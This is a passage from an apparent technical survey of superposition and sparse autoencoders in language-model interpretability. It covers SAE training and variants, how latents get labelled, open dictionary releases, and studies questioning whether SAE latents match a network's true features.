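A red circle gives h = 1, a blue square gives h = −1, and a blue circle gives h = 0. The next layer can recover "red" as ReLU(h) and "square" as ReLU(−h). This fails only for a red square, which gives 0, the same as a blue circle. If red and square each occur independently with probability p = 0.05, one image in 400 is a red square. The recovered values explain a fraction 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, which is 0.95 at p = 0.05 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

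A linear reading does much worse. The best linear estimate of f₁ is p + h/2, so at p = 0.05 it gives 0.55 for a red circle instead of 1, and −0.45 for a blue square instead of 0. It explains exactly half of the variance however rare the features are, because a linear function cannot map both −1 and 0 to 0 while mapping 1 to 1. A poor linear probe score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

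Sharing the number reduces the expected error only if the features are rare. Storing "red" alone and always guessing the average for "square" gives an expected squared error of p(1 − p), while storing both gives 2p². At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.0475 and 0.005. At p = 0.5, they are 0.25 and 0.5, so storing "red" alone is better.

The same method works in more dimensions. Three features fit in a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is 1 and the others are 0, the readings along the other two directions are −0.5, which a ReLU sets to 0. When two features are both 1 and the third is 0, each of the two reads as 0.5. When all three are equally active, they cancel, so no decoder can distinguish the result from an empty image.

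Nelson Elhage and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can produce such arrangements. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) describes their set-up as a small network that compresses many features into a few neurons and then reconstructs them with a ReLU. Each feature is usually zero, and some are weighted more heavily than others in the training loss. As the features became rarer, the trained networks packed more of them into shared dimensions, along nearly perpendicular directions.

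### Overlapping directions and rotated ones

The earlier example with "red" along (0.8, 0.6) and "square" along (−0.6, 0.8) is not superposition, because a rotation puts each feature on its own neuron. No rotation can do that for h = f₁ − f₂, where the two features point in opposite directions along a single axis. Shi and colleagues accordingly adopt a definition that requires the feature directions to overlap and a single decoder to recover each feature to a stated accuracy.

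Polysemantic neurons can also arise in other ways. Shi and colleagues describe work by Victor Lecomte and colleagues on networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. Random starting weights sometimes put two features on the same neuron, and training did not separate them. Bereska and colleagues add that noise during training can lead a network to spread its features over several neurons as a safeguard.

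Evidence for superposition in real language models is therefore mostly indirect. Wes Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for neurons that detect two-word compounds. Single neurons responded to a compound but also to unrelated phrases, while the sum of three neurons picked out one compound almost perfectly. We would expect this if the network stored the compound along a direction shared with other features. But the researchers did not try to count features, so their results do not show that the network had more features than neurons.

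Bereska and colleagues try to count features. They train an SAE, calculate each latent's share of the total activation, and take the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Ten equally used latents count as ten features, but if one latent accounts for nearly all the activation, the ten count as little more than one. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. In networks trained on algorithmic tasks, the count did not exceed the number of neurons, probably because the inputs were not sparse. The count is harder to trust for ordinary language models because it relies on the assumption that latents correspond to features.

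### How many neurons are enough

Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives a limit on how many features can share a given number of neurons. If at most k of d possible features are active at once, and the features have suitable directions, as random directions usually are, then on the order of k × log(d/k) neurons are enough to recover every feature exactly. For a million features with 20 active at a time, k × log(d/k) is about 216, so a few hundred neurons would be enough, up to a constant factor.

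For each activation, the decoder in this result searches all the feature values that could have produced it and picks the set with the smallest total size. If one fixed linear map has to read all the features instead, the required number of neurons grows almost as fast as k². In the example, k² × log d is about 5,500, again ignoring constants.

Storing features also takes fewer neurons than computing with them. Shi and colleagues report a result by Micah Adler and Nir Shavit about networks that detect pairs of features, such as "red and square". A layer can store which of d′ such pairs are present using a number of neurons that grows only with the logarithm of d′. But a network of fixed depth that can be set up to compute any chosen list of d′ pairs needs a width of at least about √(d′ log d′), which is several thousand neurons for a million pairs.

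The recovery results assume the decoder already has the feature directions. Nobody knows these directions for a trained language model, so an SAE must learn the directions and the feature values together.

### From an activation to a code and back

Training an SAE takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record the activation h of one layer at every token.
2. Compute the latents z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc), where W_enc is the encoder's table of weights and b_enc is a list of constants.
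3. Rebuild the activation as ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec. The columns of W_dec are directions in activation space, and together they form the dictionary.
4. Adjust all the weights to reduce the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ, averaged over the tokens.

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty, which is the sum of the latents multiplied by a constant λ. The penalty pushes most latents to zero. Each dictionary column must have length 1. Otherwise, training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns, without using fewer latents.

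In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 latents on 500 million tokens for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model whose activations at that layer have 2,304 dimensions. Each dictionary took about 12 hours to train on a single graphics processor.

The plane with three directions gives a dictionary small enough to work through by hand. Its columns are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), the encoder uses the same directions, and the constants are zero. For the activation (−0.45, 0.78), the encoder computes −0.45, 0.9 and −0.45. The ReLU leaves (0, 0.9, 0), so one active latent now represents the two neuron values. The decoder returns 0.9 × (−0.5, 0.87), which is the original activation apart from rounding.

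When two features are present at the value 1, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). The encoder gives (0.5, 0.5, 0), so the reconstruction is half the size it should be. The slower search from compressed sensing would find the right answer, (1, 1, 0). *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, lists this gap between a quick encoder and a full search as one of several separate causes of poor recovery. Researchers have mostly kept the quick encoder on purpose. According to Shi and colleagues, Senthooran Rajamanoharan's team argued that if reading a feature took an elaborate search, the network's next layer might not be able to read it either, but the team did not test this.

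Sparsity lets an SAE distinguish between rotated codes, which a variational autoencoder with normally distributed factors cannot do. In the earlier example, "red" lies along (0.8, 0.6). A dictionary that contains this direction describes a red circle with one latent of size 1. A dictionary made of the two neuron axes needs latents of 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4, so the penalty is lower for the first dictionary. This works as long as the features mostly occur separately. For a red square, the activation is (0.2, 1.4), and the neuron axes give the lower total, 1.6 compared with 2.

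Researchers judge the result by sparsity and fidelity. They usually measure sparsity by L0, the average number of active latents. One measure of fidelity is the reconstruction error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. Another is how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A larger λ lowers L0 but worsens fidelity on both measures.

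### Shrinkage and how the variants avoid it

The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose a feature has the true strength a = 1, only one latent represents it, and λ = 0.4. Training then chooses z to minimise

(a − z)² + λz

The slope of this expression is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2 = 0.8. The SAE detects the feature but underestimates it by 20 per cent, because lowering z from 1 to 0.8 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. The loss is 0.36 at z = 0.8 and 0.4 at z = 1. Multiplying every latent by 1.25 afterwards would not fix this, because a feature of strength 5 comes out as 4.8 and needs a factor of only 1.04.

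Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use one part of the encoder to decide which latents are active and another to estimate their size. The penalty applies only to the first part. Shi and colleagues report that at many points in the networks tested, gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs for the same fidelity. Most of the gain came from better directions, and only a small part from removing shrinkage. Human judges who did not know which SAE a latent came from found the gated latents about as interpretable as the ordinary ones.

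JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a threshold θ. The latent keeps its full value above θ and is zero below it. The penalty is λ times the number of active latents, so it no longer depends on their size. In the example, setting z = 1 gives a loss of 0.4 and switching the latent off gives a loss of 1, so the latent stays on at its correct value. It would switch off if a were below √0.4, or about 0.63. The number of active latents changes only in jumps and so has no useful slope, which is why training relies on an approximate slope near the threshold.

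TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the K strongest latents for each token. This fixes L0 in advance, but a comma gets as many latents as a word with a complicated meaning. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of tokens, so K is the average number of latents per token. After training, it switches to a fixed threshold so that a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same strengths for three latents.

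| Rule | Token A: strengths 5, 4, 3 | Token B: strengths 2, 0.5, 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 0.5, 0.4 |
| JumpReLU with thresholds 1, 1 and 3.5 | 5, 4, 0 | 2, 0, 0 |
| TopK with K = 2 | 5, 4, 0 | 2, 0.5, 0 |
| BatchTopK with an average of 2 | 5, 4, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |

The choice of K can greatly affect how many features TopK recovers. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data with 128 known features, in which TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them at K = 20 but only 23.4 per cent at K = 50.

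Another problem with large dictionaries is that latents can stop activating. A "dead" latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so it receives no gradient and training can't improve it. Leo Gao and colleagues, who introduced the TopK version for language models, found that up to 90 per cent of latents in large dictionaries died. They reduced this to 7 per cent in their largest dictionary by choosing better starting weights and training the dead latents to reconstruct what the active ones missed.

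Matryoshka SAEs address absorption, a fault that all these sparsity rules share. If the dictionary has only "red" and "square" latents, representing a red square takes both, each with size 1. If it also has a "red square" latent, that one is enough, with size 1.41. Using the single latent lowers both the L1 penalty and the count of active latents, so the "red" latent can stay at zero on red squares. Bart Bussmann and colleagues designed a method to reduce this, named after Russian nesting dolls. The first small group of latents must reconstruct the activation by itself, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full dictionary. A small group has no room for special cases, so general latents tend to fill it. In a test based on the first letters of words, this cut the absorption score from 0.49 to 0.05, while the explained variance fell by two percentage points. On networks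 that play board games, where many of the true features are available for comparison, the nested version did no better than the others.

All of these versions try to rebuild the whole activation, including parts that the network may ignore. Dan Braun and colleagues instead train an SAE so that the language model's output stays the same when the reconstruction replaces the activation. In one layer, an ordinary SAE had 593 latents clustered around a direction with high variance, while one of theirs had two. Disturbing that direction barely changed the output, so most of the 593 latents described something with little effect on the network's prediction.

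### How a latent gets its label

Training produces latents identified only by number. To label one by hand, a researcher collects the texts on which it is most active, looks for what they have in common and writes a short description. Including texts that activate the latent weakly helps, because the strongest examples may all come from one narrow case.

A researcher can also start with a concept and look for latents that respond to it. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes comparing each latent's average activation on texts that have a property with its average on texts that don't. In one example, a Qwen model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. Ranking the latents by their activity on that answer led to one that responds to Chinese text.

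Nobody can label millions of latents by hand, so researchers give the activating texts to another language model and ask it for a description. They then test the description on texts that model has not seen. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which a model first writes an explanation from texts that do and don't activate the latent. The model then receives the explanation with a shuffled list of texts and picks out the ones it thinks activate the latent. If it sorts 17 of 20 correctly, the description scores 85 per cent. In an older method, the model predicts the activation strength at every token, and researchers correlate the predictions with the real values.

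The score depends heavily on which texts serve as negative examples. Suppose a latent responds only to dogs but is labelled "animals". If the test uses ten texts about dogs and ten random texts, one of which mentions a horse, the label is correct for 19 of the 20. If the ten negative texts are all about cats and horses, it is correct for only ten. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore regard a description as better supported if it has passed tests with such hard negatives, and if it doesn't fit other latents equally well.

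Most descriptions of a latent are based on the input texts that activate it. A description can also cover the output, such as which words become more likely when the latent is active. The two can differ. For example, a latent that is active after an opening bracket may mainly make a closing bracket more likely, and a label based only on the input would leave this out.

McDougall and colleagues found that rarely active latents tend to score better than frequently active ones, and that wider dictionaries made little difference. High scores have limited meaning, however, because Korznikov and colleagues obtained nearly the same scores from dictionaries whose directions had stayed close to random.

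### From 4,096 latents to 34 million

In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on a one-layer language model. In their main run, they decomposed the activations of its 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, including some for DNA sequences and legal language. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied the same idea to other small language models that year. Their latents scored higher on automated labelling than neurons or directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis. These results made the method popular, but they did not show whether it would work on a model that people use in practice.

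Two projects applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to large language models in 2024. Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained an SAE with 34 million latents on activations from Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, although the SAE was trained only on text. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4 and found that reconstruction error fell predictably as the number of latents grew.

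These totals can overstate the number of features. According to Shi and colleagues, only about 12 million of the 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet were ever active. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 open SAEs, in 2024 and warned that many of its latents probably overlap, so 30 million latents would not mean 30 million features. Producing the set took more than a fifth of the computation used to train GPT-3.

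### Open releases in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers can afford to train dictionaries at that scale, so much of the field depends on released ones. In December 2025, Google DeepMind announced *Gemma Scope 2*, which it called the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory up to then. Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total. The release covers all five sizes of the Gemma 3 language model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs at three places in every layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the neurons and the running total that passes from layer to layer. The dictionaries have between about 16,000 and a million latents.

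*Qwen-Scope*, from May 2026, is the largest later release described in comparable detail. It covers every layer of seven Qwen models with up to 35 billion parameters. Each dictionary has 32,000 to 128,000 latents, of which 50 or 100 are active at a time. It has two SAEs per layer, or 544 in total. *Gemma Scope 2* still appears to be the larger collection, because it has at least 12 SAEs per layer for each model, not counting the versions adjusted for chat.

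Other releases cover larger models but fewer layers. The company Goodfire has published SAEs for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, and its *Under the hood of a reasoning model* presents two for DeepSeek's R1, which it calls the first public SAEs for a model that large. Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up latents and the texts that activate them, also lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Storage is one reason such releases rarely cover every layer. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* reports that the compressed activations of one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, recorded over 3 billion tokens, took up about 33 terabytes.

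More open dictionaries are available, but not every laboratory is still working to improve the method. In *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, the Google DeepMind team says it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. McDougall and colleagues say they are less interested in new SAE designs than in using existing ones to debug strange behaviour in models.

### Transcoders and networks with sparse weights

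An SAE describes an activation but not how the network computed it. A transcoder, which Jacob Dunefsky and colleagues introduced in 2024, approximates one block of neurons by turning the block's input into a sparse code and predicting the block's output from that code. Each latent therefore has one direction for reading the input and another for writing to the output, which makes connections between layers easy to calculate. If an early latent has the value 2, and its writing direction has an inner product of 0.4 with the reading direction of a later latent, it adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the later latent's input. The 0.4 depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. Transcoders are therefore useful for tracing circuits of features, but the calculation holds the attention pattern fixed and describes the transcoder rather than the original block. Results on the accuracy of transcoders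 conflict. Dunefsky and colleagues found that they matched or beat SAEs on three small models, while the first Gemma Scope release reported that they were worse in all six layers it compared. Some transcoder features may also correspond to neurons that were already in the network, since the subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many of them as "neurons in disguise".

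Another approach is to train a network to be easier to interpret from the start, which was the second remedy Olah and colleagues saw for polysemantic neurons. In a weight-sparse network, most weights are zero. One way to train it is to keep only the largest weights after each training step and reset the others to zero. A neuron might then have five incoming connections instead of two thousand, and a person could check all five. OpenAI applied this idea to language models in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*. Sparse weights do not guarantee that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron with only two connections, one from "red" and one from "square", still responds to both. A sparse network also has fewer weights to store what it learns, so it probably has to be wider to perform as well as an ordinary one. Studying a sparse network, like studying a disentangled model,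 explains only that model.

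## Whether sparse latents are the network's own features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can sometimes reconstruct activations well with few active latents even if those latents are not the features the network itself uses, because its training objective contains only the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty. Limiting the SAE to 20 directions per token, for example, leaves little room for error but does not guarantee that the directions are the network's own.

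### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A wide dictionary often has several specialised latents where a narrow one has a single general latent, which researchers call feature splitting. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues found several latents for apostrophes, each active in a different context. Specialised latents may be finer features that a narrow dictionary misses, but splitting can also lower the training loss when there is nothing finer to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower loss (error plus penalty) than the best dictionary with two latents, for every penalty weight up to about 7.

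Wide dictionaries also contain latents that look like combinations of simpler features. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the 49,152 directions in a GPT-2 dictionary. With only 2,304 latents, about four of them used per direction, it explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions. This suggests that many of the original latents are compounds like "red square", although they analysed only the directions and not what the network does with them.

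Absorption, in which a specific latent takes over from a general one, is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma-2-2B that detects words beginning with S. It agreed well with a probe for that property but did not activate on the word "short", where a latent for "short" activated instead. Removing the "short" latent lowered the score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the "begins with S" direction from the "short" latent. Someone who labelled the first latent from its strongest examples would see only words beginning with S and have no reason to suspect exceptions.

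As the earlier "red square" latent showed, sparsity rewards this arrangement. In fact, the penalty falls steadily as one latent takes over from the other. Let w₁ be the direction for "begins with S" and w₂ the direction for "is the word short", both of length 1 and perpendicular to each other. The word "short" gives the activation w₁ + w₂, and other S words give w₁. A dictionary with the columns w₁ and w₂ represents "short" with two latents of size 1, so the L1 penalty is proportional to 2. Now move a share δ of the first direction into the second column:

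- The columns become w₁ and w₂ + δw₁.
- The latents for "short" become 1 − δ and 1.
- The reconstruction is (1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂, as before.

The reconstruction is exact for every δ between 0 and 1, but the sum of the latents falls from 2 to 1 as δ increases. At δ = 1, the first latent is zero on "short". The second column is now longer than 1, which SAEs with an L1 penalty normally don't allow. Rescaling it to length 1 changes the sum to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 to 1.41.

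This calculation shows that absorption gives a lower training loss than the correct answer, but not that training always leads to it. It also shows that absorption does not depend on superposition, since the two directions don't overlap. In the dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues tested, the average absorption rate reached about 0.35 and was higher for wider and sparser dictionaries. The rate depends on thresholds that they set by hand, and they measured it only for first letters.

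Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, try to reduce absorption by breaking up features that occur together. They replace 30 per cent of the words in the training text with "..." before recording the activations. On Gemma-2-2B, their score for avoiding absorption rose from 90.8 to 94.6 out of 100 with 20 active latents per token, but fell slightly with 80 or 160. Masking is limited here because "short" begins with S whatever words surround it.

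Hedging occurs when a dictionary has fewer latents than there are features, so a latent can reduce the reconstruction error by mixing features that tend to occur together. Suppose half of the red images show a square, squares are always red, and the dictionary has room for only one latent. A latent that points exactly along "red" misses "square" whenever it occurs, which gives an average squared error of 0.5 on red images. The best single direction is 0.85 times "red" plus 0.53 times "square", with an error of 0.19, but it matches neither feature. However, the network may itself merge correlated features, in which case the mixed latent would describe it correctly.

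Changing a dictionary's width therefore tends to reduce one fault while worsening another. SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs, compared dictionaries of about 4,000 and 65,000 latents. The wider ones had better reconstruction and automated interpretability scores for every design, but worse absorption for every design except the Matryoshka SAE.

### A test with known features

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from features they chose themselves. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying strengths. They then trained four kinds of SAE, each with 3,200 latents and an average of 20 active, to match the true number of features and the number active at once. For each true direction, they found the nearest direction in the SAE's dictionary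 and checked whether the cosine of the angle between them was above 0.8.

| Feature frequencies | SAE | Features recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | TopK | 99.9% | not stated |
| All equal | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | about 67% |
| Varying widely | TopK | 43% | about 71% |
| Varying widely | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | 7–9% | about 71% |

When all features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200, though its reconstruction would have looked respectable to someone who did not know the true features. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK did better because its fixed limit on every activation allows fewer alternative solutions.

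In the more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs found mostly the common ones. The most common 9 per cent of features account for about 59 per cent of all occurrences in this distribution, so an SAE can miss most features and still reconstruct activations well. But many of the features people hope to find in a language model may well be rare, such as one for an unusual kind of deception.

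The test may be harder than a real one in one respect, because more features are active relative to the number of dimensions. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed-sensing formula k × log(d/k) gives about 101, which is as large as the number of dimensions, so even a decoder that knew the true directions might not recover all the feature values. For the dictionaries that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents out of 73,728, the formula gives about 980, well below the layer's 2,304 dimensions. Still, TopK's near-perfect result shows that the directions were recoverable when all features were equally common.

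Their artificial features were also independent, unlike those of a real network. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, the three weaker designs again explained most of the variance (77 to 89 per cent), but the average cosine between true features and their nearest latents was only 0.31 to 0.50. For TopK, the average cosine was 0.64 and 0.83 at the two sparsity levels tested.

A latent can have the right direction and still be wrong, because the encoder must also activate it at the right time. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on artificial data in which a well-trained SAE matched 22 features with a cosine similarity above 0.90. Two of the matching latents never activated when their feature was present, and in a deliberately degraded SAE up to 17 failed this way.

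### Dictionaries with random parts

On real language models, Korznikov and colleagues replaced the missing ground truth with controls. If a test score reflects what an SAE has learned, an SAE that is prevented from learning should score much worse. They trained three such controls:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random dictionary directions throughout training.
- The soft-frozen decoder may change its directions, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
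- The frozen encoder keeps its random encoder weights, so training can set the thresholds but not which pattern each latent looks for.

They used three tests besides reconstruction. The interpretability test is the usual automated scoring of latents' descriptions. The probing test picks the latent that best separates texts with and without a property, such as positive sentiment, and measures the accuracy of a classifier that uses only that latent. The editing test transfers latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

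In the paper's main comparison, the best control for each test scored 0.87 on interpretability against 0.90 for trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. The table gives separate results for BatchTopK at one layer of Gemma-2-2B.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
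| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single control matched the trained SAE on every measure. The editing score averages the share of intended changes and the share of other facts preserved, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5, and the frozen decoder's 0.55 is poor. At the two other sites tested, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama-3-8B, even trained SAEs scored only about 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, so the comparison there is not very informative. In the comparisons that Korznikov and colleagues repeated with three random seeds, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 for reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

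The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any of the 73,728 directions, which rules out close matches. But a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a perpendicular part of length 0.6, and training can point that part at a real feature, so the latent could have a cosine of about 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When the researchers raised the minimum cosine to 0.95, which reduces the possible match to about 0.31, probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68, so some of the performance needs very little movement from the starting directions.

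This is consistent with ordinary training, where one JumpReLU SAE explained 80 per cent of the variance after 5 per cent of the training steps, even though most of its directions had hardly moved. By the end of training it explained 86 per cent. Korznikov and colleagues think that SAEs may get much of their performance by choosing well from a large random dictionary, but they do not claim to have confirmed this.

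The controls are strong evidence that these scores don't prove an SAE has found the true features, but much weaker evidence that it hasn't found them. Parts of each control still learn from real activations, and a test that can't distinguish good directions from random ones can't show that the trained directions are bad. Other tests do distinguish trained directions from random ones. Makelov and colleagues edited a few latents to try to control GPT-2's answer in a task where it must work out which of two people receives an object, and a frozen random decoder did markedly worse than trained dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not of SAEs in general.

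### Networks that have learned nothing

A different control randomises the language model's weights and trains the SAE normally. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that SAEs could still produce interpretable latents. This can happen because a random network still gives different words different activations, so a latent can respond to a word or a group of similar inputs. The latent's label may accurately describe the text without describing anything the network has learned.

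The result shows that interpretable latents alone are not evidence of learned computation, but SAEs can still capture more in trained networks than in random ones. Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on networks that play chess, where the position of every piece is known, and the latents captured the board much better for a trained network than for a random one. A few properties were easy to read even from the random network. For example, probes scored 0.89 on whether a player could still castle, because this is partly predictable from the number of moves played.

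People can also find meaning in random directions. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators the sentences that most strongly activated various directions in the language model BERT. The annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for individual neurons, 82 per cent of those for random directions, and only 14 per cent of randomly selected sets of sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the sentences that most strongly activate almost any direction will have something in common. The patterns also changed with the collection of text used, and annotators confidently described one neuron in three incompatible ways, each based on a different collection.

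### How reliable the benchmarks are

Some comparisons between SAEs are uncertain because the tests are noisy. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the SAEBench tests five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. From the spread, he calculated how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is likely to be real.

| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
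|---|---|---|
| Probing with five latents, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing with one latent, five datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Editing, combined score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Trained and partly random SAEs differ by 0.03 in the headline single-latent probing result, less than the 0.035 needed to trust a difference between two individual scores. Korznikov and colleagues averaged three seeds, which reduces the noise, but the test is still a poor way to tell whether there is a small advantage.

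Two of the tests have a more basic fault, since they can score a barely trained SAE higher than a finished one. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents linked to one category, such as a profession, and checks whether this harms recognition of that category more than recognition of others. Spurious correlation removal trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data where all doctors are men, and checks whether removing latents reduces the bias. When Chanin removed 500 latents, scores on both tests fell as the SAE trained. He recommends against using either.

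Chanin also trained SAEs on artificial data with 16,384 known features and compared them with a perfect reference, which contained the 4,096 most common features and returned their exact values. According to Shi and colleagues, the perfect reference scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. Probing accuracy was above 0.99 for SAEs whose average match with the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, so it could not separate good SAEs from mediocre ones. Chanin could not use artificial data to check the interpretability and editing tests, because artificial features have no meaning in words.

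The tests are least useful for the small design changes that most new papers propose. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAEs with three seeds each and compared them on 34 measures. Only seven of the measures distinguished the four SAEs better than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction, whose link with true features is in doubt.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, point out that most SAE scores count every latent equally, although some latents contribute far more than others. In the SAEs they studied, the ten most frequently active latents typically supplied 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input, and over 30 per cent in some. The latents that contributed most were less interpretable and more redundant than the rest. A dictionary of 16,000 latents can therefore have a good average score even if the latents that contribute most on a typical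 input are hard to describe.

### What the dictionary leaves out

Every SAE also leaves part of the activation unexplained. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Adly Templeton and colleagues reported that their SAEs explained at least 65 per cent of the variance, so up to 35 per cent was missing. Wider dictionaries help, but perhaps only up to a point. Joshua Engels and colleagues fitted this curve to open SAEs for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

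unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of latents)^(−0.317)

It gives about 31 per cent for 16,000 latents and 22 per cent for a million, and never falls below 18.6 per cent. That floor is an extrapolation, and a different kind of dictionary might go below it.

The reconstruction error is partly systematic. Engels and colleagues used a simple linear model to predict the squared size of the error from the activation, and it explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variation. Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones. Some of the error may come from rare features, and some from information that is present on almost every input and so doesn't suit a sparse code.

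The size of an SAE's reconstruction error does not show how much the error affects the model's output. In a 2026 study of Claude models, Wes Gurnee and colleagues split the activation associated with a concept into a small part, chosen for its influence on the model's words, and a remainder. The small part made up 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 per cent. Shi and colleagues caution that the study is self-published, uses models that outsiders can't inspect, and has no known replication. If the result holds more widely, an SAE could explain over 90 per cent of the variance and still miss most of what determines an answer.

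### Features that are not single directions

An SAE represents each feature as a direction with one number for its strength, but some features may need more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they took the plane containing the circle and copied only the activations in that plane from one prompt to another. This had most of the effect of copying the whole layer, which is evidence that the plane carries the relevant information, but not that the model calculates with the circle. Other researchers have produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features, so the circle may not be a single feature.

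A sparse dictionary can cover a circle only by using separate latents for different parts of it. Usha Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on curved features in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the SAEs used many more latents than the features had dimensions. Latents for years responded to particular decades or final digits. Each latent's label may be accurate, but one label doesn't show that years form a curve or which other latents belong to it. Decoder directions alone were not always enough to find all the latents for a curve. For colours, days and temperatures, it helped to look at which latents were active together.

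### Whether two training runs agree

If SAEs recover the network's own features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn the same latents. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learn different features. Leask and colleagues found closer agreement when they trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents: 94 per cent of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

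Such figures depend on the rule for matching latents. Suppose one run covers a circle of hues with six latents, spaced every 60 degrees starting at 0, and another run does the same starting at 30. Both cover the circle equally well, and each latent has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with its nearest counterparts in the other run. At a threshold of 0.7, all the latents count as matched, although no latent in one dictionary represents the same hue as any latent in the other.

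Seeds may also matter more for some latents than for others. Shi and colleagues describe work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who estimated how likely each latent was to reappear in a new run. The stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns, but together they occupied much the same subspace in every run. If so, the unstable latents capture much the same information in each run but divide it into different directions, so a label for one of them would not carry over to another run.

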